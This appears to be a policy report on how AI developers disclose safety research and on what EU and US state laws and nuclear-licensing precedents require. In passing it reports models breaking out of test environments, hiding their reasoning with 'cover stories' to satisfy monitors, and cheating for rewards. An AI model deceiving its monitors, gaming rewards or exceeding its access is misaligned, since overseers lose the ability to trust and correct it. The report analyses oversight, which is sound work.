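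Even a detailed account can leave out facts that readers need to interpret it. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, listed questions about the hacking incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered. One was which models, dates and kinds of test the figure of 141,006 covered. The letter describes this figure as the number of test runs that Anthropic reviewed, but thezvi took it as the number of times a model had unintended internet access. If only some of the reviewed runs had internet access, the three break-ins happened in a larger share of the runs where a break-in was possible. The office also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no others.

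### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's policy also requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of improving how it finds jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, its internal method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance how it would measure success and that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. On October 19, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal, after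 comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

The goal resembles an entry in a register of studies, because Anthropic stated what it would attempt, by when and how it would judge the result. Readers could have asked why if Anthropic had quietly dropped it. But a roadmap lists what the developer wants to achieve, and a safety case needs findings about the models and safeguards it already has. Meeting this goal meant that Anthropic's system was at least as good as hundreds of outsiders at finding ways past its bioweapon filters. That success could also mean the filters were weak, so a board relying on them would want to know how many ways past them the system found, how serious they were and how many still worked.

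Anthropic met two goals in April that did not require it to publish any findings. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which it could do before the projects had found anything. The other was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic announced the report's completion without including any of its findings.

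Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to publish the status of its security projects, alignment assessments and red-teaming, along with "noteworthy findings" from them, for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring reports on ongoing research. It applies at a high capability threshold, although the same information could also help readers of risk reports on weaker models.

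### Accounts of withheld research

Almost all the information so far comes from the developers themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and risk reports for making the company more transparent, but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. Thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic revealed in August, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Staff accounts are one of the few ways to test that presumption, and their quality varies a good deal.

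The best-sourced account is a December 2025 Wired report that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm that AI might do. Wired relied on four people familiar with the matter and on a parting message from Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company. He told colleagues that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. The company replied that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption. Because it cites a written message from a named author, the report is fairly strong evidence that some researchers felt pressure. It is only indirect evidence about safety cases, which seldom depend on studies of the labour market.

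The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, which is good evidence of a general change in policy. One current employee also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. If that is true, DeepMind withheld the kind of counter-evidence a safety case should discuss, but the claim rests on one unnamed person. The same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which suggests that it was avoiding public quarrels as well as protecting its own product. DeepMind said that it remained committed to research and that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

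The account with the most sources is the one mentioned earlier, in which internal models hid their reasoning. Axios published it on November 24, 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, many employees questioned whether the unreleased models were too powerful to deploy. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Another worry was that models were learning to cheat for rewards.

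With so many sources, we can be fairly confident that the worry is widespread, but we are less confident about what the models did. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even if doing so has drawbacks. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. In their replies, neither company confirmed or denied that the models conceal their reasoning.

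California has made a more specific allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Documents could settle that allegation, but the number alone doesn't show how many of the incidents OpenAI had kept private. Four outside evaluators, including METR, are also due to gain access to OpenAI's internal models and records.

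### Models that nobody outside can use

Developers disclose much of what they share when they release a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently held models back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

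These decisions may well protect the public, but they also remove the usual occasion for publishing evidence. In 2025 OpenAI promised to publish test results for major deployments, so the promise might never cover a model used only by staff. Anthropic's rule for riskier internal models still applies, and gives the company 30 days to publish its analysis. But Anthropic decides whether a model falls under the rule, using test results that outsiders haven't seen.

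## What do AI laws and codes require?

Developers wrote the policies described above and can change them, but laws leave them less choice. The main laws on safety documents for frontier AI are the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice explaining how to comply, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

To compare them, suppose the developer in our example publishes the virus trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it, but leaves out three things. A second trial with better prompts has started, but nobody has seen any data (a pending study). A smaller trial has finished, and the model did help its volunteers (an unpublished contrary result). Some red-teamers doubt that they got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would, but nobody is studying the question (an unresolved doubt).

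None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to report pending studies. A developer following the EU code would have to give the regulator the contrary result and the substance of the doubt. The American laws mostly require summaries, so whether the developer has to mention any of the three may depend on what it has already told the public.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious harm to public health and safety. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out detailed steps for doing this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. Companies can show compliance in other ways, and following the code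 does not conclusively prove it.

The contrary result is the easiest of the three, because a signatory's model report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The code counts "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people, as evaluations, so the smaller trial would belong in the report. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Random samples make it harder to show only favorable transcripts.

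It is less clear whether developers must disclose interim results. A developer could argue that a half-finished trial has no results yet, but the report must also contain "any information relevant to understanding" the findings of the company's risk analysis, which would seem to include early data that contradict those findings.

The code also addresses much of the red-teamers' doubt. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the defeaters that safety engineers record. If the argument depends on the testers' prompts being as good as an attacker's, the developer should report that better prompts could undermine it. The developer must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and leave a safety margin in case its tests failed to bring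 out the model's full capabilities.

The AI Office would learn from the report that the argument fails if better prompts help novices, but not necessarily that a trial of better prompts is under way and will finish in two weeks. An official deciding how closely to watch the release would want to know both.

Once the trial finishes, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". A clear benefit to the volunteers would surely count. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, under which such a result can wait for the next regular report. The code's deadline is loose, though. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, then five business days from its own approval of the text to share it.

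A developer can release a model up to 15 business days before it sends the full report, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must first provide an interim report that explains its reasons for going ahead but need not contain the full test results. The regulator could therefore learn of a trial that contradicts the safety case three weeks after the model's public release.

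The code deals with unfinished work most directly in its rules on serious incidents, such as a cyberattack that involves the developer's model. A developer that doesn't yet have some of the required information must record the gap in its report. It must then send a further report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The same arrangement would suit a pending study that bears on a key claim. The developer would tell the regulator what it doesn't know yet and report back on a schedule.

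Signatories must include as evidence any available reports from independent evaluators involved in their testing and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If independent evaluators test a released model and follow the agreed rules, the developer normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

Almost all of this information goes to the AI Office. The developer must give the office an unredacted model report, unless national security law requires redactions. It has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information first. The public might see only a high-level description of the developer's findings that doesn't mention the contrary trial.

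Article 91 of the act also lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 101 allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines.

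An accurate answer can still be "incomplete". If the Commission asked for every finished or unfinished study that bears on biological risk, the developer could not safely leave out the second trial. The EU rules can therefore cover a pending study, but only if an official thinks to ask. Asking every developer a standard question would solve this, because officials would not need to know about any particular study beforehand.

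### What California requires developers to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its strictest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

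When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report contains "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law covers assessments the developer carried out under its own published safety framework. If the framework calls for one virus trial before release, the developer could argue that the smaller trial was separate research and did not need to be in the report.

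A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction. If it leaves the smaller trial out of a summary, that isn't a redaction, so readers see no sign that anything is missing.

Unlike the EU code, SB 53 imposes no general duty to update the transparency report when new evidence arrives. The developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the second trial finished a month after release and showed a large benefit to novices, the developer could leave the public report unchanged.

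SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to list its pending studies would therefore have to do so. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

The law also covers models that only a developer's staff can use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. This duty applies even when the developer withholds a model from release, whereas an EU model report is due only when a model goes on the market. The summaries are confidential. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

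The state office therefore receives information that the public doesn't, but it may not receive much detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about models used internally. It proposes a list that includes scores on misalignment tests and an account of how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. A summary that followed this list would probably include a contrary result from one of those tests. But the list has no entry for studies still running, so the developer would still decide whether to disclose the pending trial.

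California's rules on "critical safety incidents" can also require a developer to report a finding. One kind of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the press reports described earlier, internal models wrote "cover story" reasoning to satisfy monitors. If so, that behaviour might qualify.

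But the definition excludes behaviour during a test "designed to elicit" it. A developer that catches a model deceiving its monitors during ordinary work may have to tell the state, but it need not file an incident report if it provokes the same behaviour in an experiment. The exclusion has a good reason, since companies might otherwise avoid running such experiments, but it also means the state may not hear about the warnings those experiments are meant to provide.

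### Could a half-truth breach SB 53?

A transparency report that omits the smaller trial might still break another rule in SB 53, which bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. The ban applies to any such statement, including one in a blog post or interview.

Suppose the developer writes that novices "did no better with the model in a controlled trial". This is true of the trial it published, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the evidence as a whole shows no benefit, which the developer knows to be doubtful. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so on its plain wording, a statement about safety research can breach the law even if it is accurate.

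The developer could reply that the smaller trial was too weak to matter, and the law doesn't define "materially". It could also rely on the exception for a statement "made in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold, so a team that honestly but carelessly dismissed the smaller trial would meet the first and perhaps fail the second. The exception was a late addition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

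The law also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. The people who wrote the statement may not have known about the smaller trial, even though their colleagues ran it. The ban applies to the company as a whole, but the law doesn't specify whether the writers' ignorance would make the statement reasonable. The answer could easily decide a case, because a large developer runs so many tests that the people writing its statements will often be unaware of some. A generous reading of the exception would also reward companies for keeping them unaware.

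The pending trial is a weaker basis for a case against the developer. Not mentioning a study that has no data yet misleads nobody unless the developer has implied that its testing is complete. If staff have seen bad interim results, though, leaving them out is much like leaving out the smaller trial. Omitting the red-teamers' doubt is a problem if the developer claims "our testers matched the best attackers", but probably not if it only reports what the testers did.

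The ban doesn't seem to cover a pure omission, because it applies only to misleading statements. The history of New York's law supports this reading. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the original 2025 bill barred developers from knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about certain safety documents. The amended law uses the same wording as California's and doesn't mention omissions. A developer could argue that New York's lawmakers considered liability for silence and dropped it. That argument is much weaker for half-truths, since a half-truth is itself a statement.

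California's lawmakers also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. They wrote in their findings that public trust would benefit from access to information as companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts". This supports the case against half-truths, but a general finding can't create a duty to publish every study. Courts have spent much longer on the distinction between half-truths and silence in securities law, which a later section covers.

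A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, objects that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because their statements might be judged misleading. The mandatory reports limit this effect, since a large developer can't release a frontier model and stay completely silent. But much of what Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report was voluntary, and a cautious legal department could cut such material without breaking the law.

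The penalty is small compared with the EU's. A large developer faces up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million. The EU maximum for a company with yearly revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

### New York and Illinois

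New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same transparency reports and has the same ban on misleading statements, so our developer would probably have the same duties as in California.

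The main difference is that New York can add to them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries about internal use, and developers will need its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than every three months. The office can also make rules to implement the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require a register of studies, or at least a list of those still running. A developer might challenge such a rule as exceeding the office's authority, but the office could attempt it without a new statute.

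Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it goes significantly further than California's and New York's laws because it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm Akerman notes that the other two states do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

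The audit could do more than the reports to reveal missing research. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with a section that includes the ban on misleading statements. To check a claim that novices gained nothing from the model, an auditor would reasonably want to see every trial, published or not.

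A less ambitious auditor could interpret the task as only confirming that the developer followed its procedures. The law doesn't direct auditors to look for unpublished studies, and the developer can restrict auditors' note-taking and copying or require them to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so nobody will know how thorough the audits are for some time.

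### Protection for staff who speak up

A regulator that receives only summaries may depend on employees to learn what the summaries leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may take information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

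The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. A researcher who knows about the smaller trial might struggle to show a specific danger, since the result could be a fluke. She could more easily argue that the result makes a public statement misleading and therefore reveals a violation, so the ban on half-truths also widens the protection for staff. She would have a harder time if the company had said nothing about its trials, because there might be neither a clear danger nor a violation to report.

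Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the concerns every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A director could learn this way about a result that the safety case leaves out. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

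The protection has gaps. Lawmakers removed contractors from it, although contractors may do much of the testing. Researchers whose jobs don't involve critical safety incidents must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The section doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it would not obviously protect staff who described hidden reasoning to the press.

Illinois's Senate-passed text has similar protections and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, a separate directive protects whistleblowers, and the code of practice treats a lack of retaliation as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk.

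### Voluntary testing by the US government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had finalised a framework for this testing by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September. Neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or disclose which companies took part.

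OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Access to a model lets officials run their own tests, which might well uncover the problem that the smaller trial found, but it doesn't necessarily show them the developer's own research. While the framework remained secret, outsiders could not tell whether companies were asked about unpublished results or ongoing studies.

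| Instrument | Who receives the information | Reach to unfinished or unpublished research | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Contrary results and most doubts; pending studies if the Commission asks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, transparency report | Public | Results of assessments under the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
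| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Whatever the company's risk assessments cover | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, ban on misleading statements | Applies to statements made to anyone | Any research whose absence makes a statement materially misleading | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Public and a state office | As in California, but the office may add duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
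| SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | Public, state authorities and an auditor | As in California, but the auditor may see unpublished material | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal testing framework | Federal government | Unknown in September 2026 | Participation is voluntary |

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois could not enforce these duties in 2026, because neither law had taken effect. California could, and its attorney general has sued OpenAI over the alleged loss of control described earlier. A court could rule on that case without deciding whether a developer breaks the law by leaving research out of an otherwise accurate statement. For now, a developer's lawyers have to answer that question from the wording of SB 53, which gives little guidance on the hardest cases, such as a worrying interim result or a study that the people who wrote the safety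 case never knew about.

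## How have nuclear licensing and environmental review treated unresolved questions?

For more than sixty years, US regulators have required any company that wants to build a reactor to say which parts of the design still need safety research, what research it will do and when it expects the answers. Until 2025, a similar rule governed how federal agencies dealt with missing information in environmental reviews. In both fields, courts and licensing boards have had to decide when naming an open question is enough and when the project has to wait for the answer.

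### Listing unfinished research

Under the traditional US procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. It applies for the permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, which does much the same job as a safety case. Section 50.34(a)(8) of the federal rules, eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, requires the report to identify any structures, systems or components that need research to confirm that their design is adequate. The report must also describe the research program and give a schedule showing that the program will resolve the safety questions by the latest date for completing construction.

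Suppose a design relies on a new kind of valve to release pressure in an emergency, and engineers have tested it only at half the pressure it would face. In its first safety report, the applicant must name the valve, describe the full-pressure tests and say when those tests will finish. When the company later applies to operate the plant, it must describe and evaluate the results in its final safety analysis report. The first report therefore works a little like a register of studies, since the regulator can ask about the valve tests if the final report doesn't mention them.

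This is close to a duty to disclose pending studies, but it covers only research that the design needs. Under this rule alone, the company could leave out an engineer's vague worry about the valve if nobody thinks it calls for research. It could also leave out an exploratory study of a component it considers proven.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required companies with pending applications to carry out a list of additional studies. One was an analysis of accidents caused by a relief valve that sticks open, as had happened at Three Mile Island. Applicants had to describe each study, how they would conduct it and when they expected to submit it. They also needed a program to ensure that the final design reflected the results. Without that program, a company could have finished every study on time and still built its original design. The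 companies named in the rule had two years from the date of their permit to complete the studies.

The NRC has used the same approach elsewhere. A rule reproduced by FindLaw requires the Department of Energy to give a schedule for resolving safety questions about a nuclear waste repository. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, keeps this duty but makes it more flexible. eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* requires an applicant with an undemonstrated design feature to provide a plan for further analysis, research, testing or gathering of experience. The plan must give "reasonable confidence" that the demonstration will be ready when the company applies to operate the plant.

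### Why a permit could come before the answers

An applicant that lists unfinished research admits that it can't yet show the plant to be safe. Under Section 50.35 of the NRC's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, the agency may still let it start building if it meets certain conditions. The applicant must have described the design and its main safety features, and any missing information must be of a kind that "can reasonably be left for later consideration". It must also have a research program reasonably designed to resolve the safety questions. The NRC needs reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the end of construction, and that the plant can operate at the chosen site without undue risk.

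The permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and gets it. The NRC may require regular progress reports on the research. It can't issue an operating licence until it has the complete final report and has found reasonable assurance that operating the plant won't endanger the public.

The main test of this arrangement was the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956, the company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a fairly new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, had a report from its safety advisers that was "at best noncommittal", but it issued a construction permit that August. Three unions, including the car workers' union, argued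 that the commission had to establish that the reactor would be safe to operate before letting anyone build it.

The commission found that "it has not been positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. But it was reasonably sure that research would settle the question, one way or the other, before the reactor was due to start. The version of section 50.35 then in force allowed applicants to leave out technical information if they stated what was missing, why, and roughly when it would be available.

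The Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. He added that reactor technology was changing so fast that engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked insoluble beforehand. The company was building at its own risk, and everyone agreed that the commission could not consider the money already spent when deciding on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power gradually, with a public hearing at each step.

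Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this was naive. He wrote that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless plant. He called the majority's reading of the law "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

Douglas had a good point about incentives, and the regulations now address it in one situation. When a company is allowed to begin limited work before it has a construction permit, the environmental review for that permit cannot consider what the company has already spent. This rule keeps sunk costs out of the written reasoning, but officials will still know that the plant is half-built.

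The reactor, known as Fermi 1, began operating in 1963. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but no significant amount of radioactive material escaped the plant. The accident shows that a list of research questions is limited to problems somebody has thought of, though one accident isn't enough to show that the commission should have refused the permit ten years earlier.

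The case supports naming a pending study early and requiring its results before the dangerous step. This works for reactors because a plant without fuel can't release radioactive material, so the public loses little if the company starts building too soon. The argument is much weaker if the first step is dangerous, or if nobody can refuse permission for the second step.

### Safety problems shared by many reactors

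By the late 1970s, the NRC was also studying "generic issues," safety problems that affected whole classes of reactors. NRC correspondence from the period refers to a January 1978 report that listed 133 of them. Staff added an issue to the program only after judging that plants could keep running, or that licensing could continue, during the longer study.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a colleague, John Abbotts, asked the NRC to stop licensing plants until it had resolved every generic issue. The NRC refused. A complete ban would have been hard to sustain, because staff would keep finding new issues as they studied the old ones, and many of the issues mattered little to a given plant. But the agency still had to explain why a particular plant could go ahead while the research continued, and at first its published safety evaluations often lacked that explanation.

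The NRC's Appeal Board, a panel that reviewed licensing decisions, considered how to treat unresolved safety problems in a case about River Bend, a plant Gulf States Utilities planned in Louisiana. According to NRC staff, the decision, ALAB-444, dates from November 23, 1977. The Appeal Board held that the staff's safety evaluation should summarise the generic problems still under study that were relevant to the type of reactor and could have significant consequences for public safety. The licensing board and the public should be able to learn how each problem applied to this reactor from the evaluation itself, without searching other documents.

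The board also gave examples of explanations that might justify a construction permit. The designers might already have solved the problem for this reactor, or there might be good reason to expect a solution before it started operating. Or the problem might not matter until the reactor had run for several years, by which time the operator would have another way to keep the reactor safe if the research had failed.

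These explanations are much more informative than a list of 133 issues. In the valve example, a reader told only that "full-pressure tests continue" learns that a study exists, but not why the builder needn't wait. Theुexplanation "The tests will finish a year before we load fuel, and we can fit a proven valve if they fail" gives that reason, and the reader can check it, for instance by asking whether the proven valve would fit.

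The ruling placed the duty on the regulator's staff, who might not know of a problem that a company had found privately. It also didn't require anyone to finish the research before the regulator issued a permit. The NRC had already issued River Bend's construction permits in March, months before the Appeal Board's decision (NRC, 1977).

The 1978 North Anna case, ALAB-491, extended the reasoning to operating licences. Licensing boards at that stage usually considered only contested matters, so they could miss an unresolved generic problem that no opponent had raised. As a lawyer explained in an NRC meeting transcript, the Appeal Board reviewed the whole record on its own initiative, including the uncontested issues.

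It concluded that a safety problem still matters to a plant when it affects others too. The record had to explain why the plant could operate without a general solution. An adequate explanation might be that the operator had fitted a solution that worked there, that the licence restricted operation enough to avoid the problem, or that the problem would arise only late in the plant's life.

The North Anna explanations are stricter than those from River Bend, as one would expect for a reactor about to start. Expecting an answer in time could be enough at the construction stage, but to operate the reactor, the operator needed a solution, a restriction or a reason why the problem would not arise for years. Studies could still be unfinished at that point, but a promise to finish them no longer justified going ahead.

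When nobody had contested an issue, the Appeal Board checked only whether the staff's explanation was plausible and, if true, enough to justify operation. This check could catch an issue the staff had ignored, but it was less likely to catch a confident explanation based on a mistaken calculation.

### Omissions and late reports

The rules described so far mostly concern research that everyone knows about. Nuclear regulators have also had to deal with companies that had information and didn't pass it on.

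Virginia Electric and Power, the company behind the North Anna nuclear plant, failed to give regulators a full and accurate account of evidence that a geological fault ran beneath the site. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the NRC to punish a "material false statement". The company argued that an omission was not a statement, and that it could not have made a false statement without knowing it was false. In 1978 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments and upheld the NRC's decision to penalise the company, holding that intent to deceive was not required.

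The NRC considered information material if it could influence a reasonable expert at the agency. Materiality also depended on the context and the stage of licensing, so companies did not have to hand over every trivial finding. When one company left out information about a geological fault, the omission counted against it even though regulators eventually decided that the fault was inactive and let the plant operate. A worrying result from unfinished research can likewise be material when the company gets it, even if later work shows that it was harmless, because the regulator might have wanted to investigate or delay in the meantime.

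The ruling doesn't establish that silence always counts as a false statement. The company had to describe the site's geology in its application, so a reader would take a description that mentioned no fault as evidence that there wasn't one. In this report's terms, leaving out the fault was closer to a half-truth than to a pure omission. The court was also interpreting a licensing statute, under which the regulator depends on applicants for much of its information. A law that only bans misleading statements to the public, as California's SB 53 does, gives a court less reason to treat silence as a false statement.

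Another duty comes from a 1973 case about McGuire, a Duke Power plant in North Carolina. The Appeal Board held that parties to a licensing case must tell the board about new information that is relevant and material to the matters it is deciding. Otherwise the board could be weighing evidence that no longer described the plant. The duty applied to the regulator's staff as well as the company.

The McGuire duty forbids a party from letting the board decide on evidence the party knows is out of date, but it doesn't require the board to wait for every study. Later decisions gave companies reasonable time to review a document internally before disclosing it, unless it revealed a serious problem or bore on matters about to come up at a hearing. A company that was unsure whether information was material was supposed to disclose it and let the board decide.

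The South Texas case tested that duty on a consultant's report. In 1981, Houston Lighting & Power hired the engineering firm Quadrex to review the design work that its contractor, Brown & Root, was doing for the South Texas nuclear plant. Quadrex delivered a highly critical report in May. The company notified NRC staff of a few of its findings as possible defects, but didn't give the licensing board the report, even though hearings on the company's competence and character were beginning that month. The board learned of the report months later, and the parties spent years arguing over what the company should have disclosed.

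The licensing board thought it should have received the report much sooner, but did not find the company unfit to hold a licence, and the NRC licensed the plant in 1988. The company could defend each choice about which findings counted as reportable defects. However, the board was judging whether the company could manage its contractor, so the review's overall verdict mattered more than any one defect. A rule that requires disclosure only of individual findings above some threshold can leave out that verdict.

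In December 1987, the NRC adopted section 50.9, which combines a duty to be accurate with a duty to report new information. Anything an applicant or operator gives the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The applicant or operator must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires it to report that information.

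The second duty applies to information whether or not it comes from a finished study. Suppose the new valve jams in an early trial on Monday, and the engineers recognise the same day that the emergency system may not work. The company would have to notify the NRC by Wednesday, even if the test program had six months left. That is much sooner than any of the AI disclosure rules would require a developer to report a bad interim result from a safety study.

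But a company breaks the notification rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant. If nobody looks at the trial data, the two-day deadline never starts. This protects companies from punishment for missing something in a large volume of data, but it also gives them some reason not to examine the data closely. The requirement that submissions be complete reduces that problem, since a company could still be punished for describing the valve as reliable without checking its own tests.

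Individual employees and contractors may also face enforcement action if they deliberately submit information they know is incomplete in a material respect. Companies and their contractors can't punish employees for reporting possible violations to the NRC, or forbid such reports in employment agreements.

Under assessment principle SC.5, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects a safety case to identify areas of optimism and uncertainty and explain their significance, as well as describe its strengths and any claimed conservatism. Optimism here means an assumption that could turn out to be too favourable, for example that a valve tested at half pressure will work at full pressure.

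ONR's principle covers important doubts that nobody has started to study, which the American research list can miss. An author has to mention these doubts and say how much the conclusion depends on them. The principle doesn't call for a schedule, so an author could follow it without telling the reader when to expect an answer. It is also guidance for ONR's inspectors on judging safety cases, and they have room to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

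### Missing information in environmental reviews

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. For projects with significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. This differs from a safety case in that a public body is responsible for the document, and the law requires the agency to know and disclose the project's likely effects but doesn't require the project to be safe or harmless.

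The White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote rules for environmental impact statements, including one on "incomplete or unavailable information". An agency that lacked information about a significant, reasonably foreseeable harm always had to say so. It also had to obtain the information if it was essential to choosing between the alternatives and the cost was not too high.

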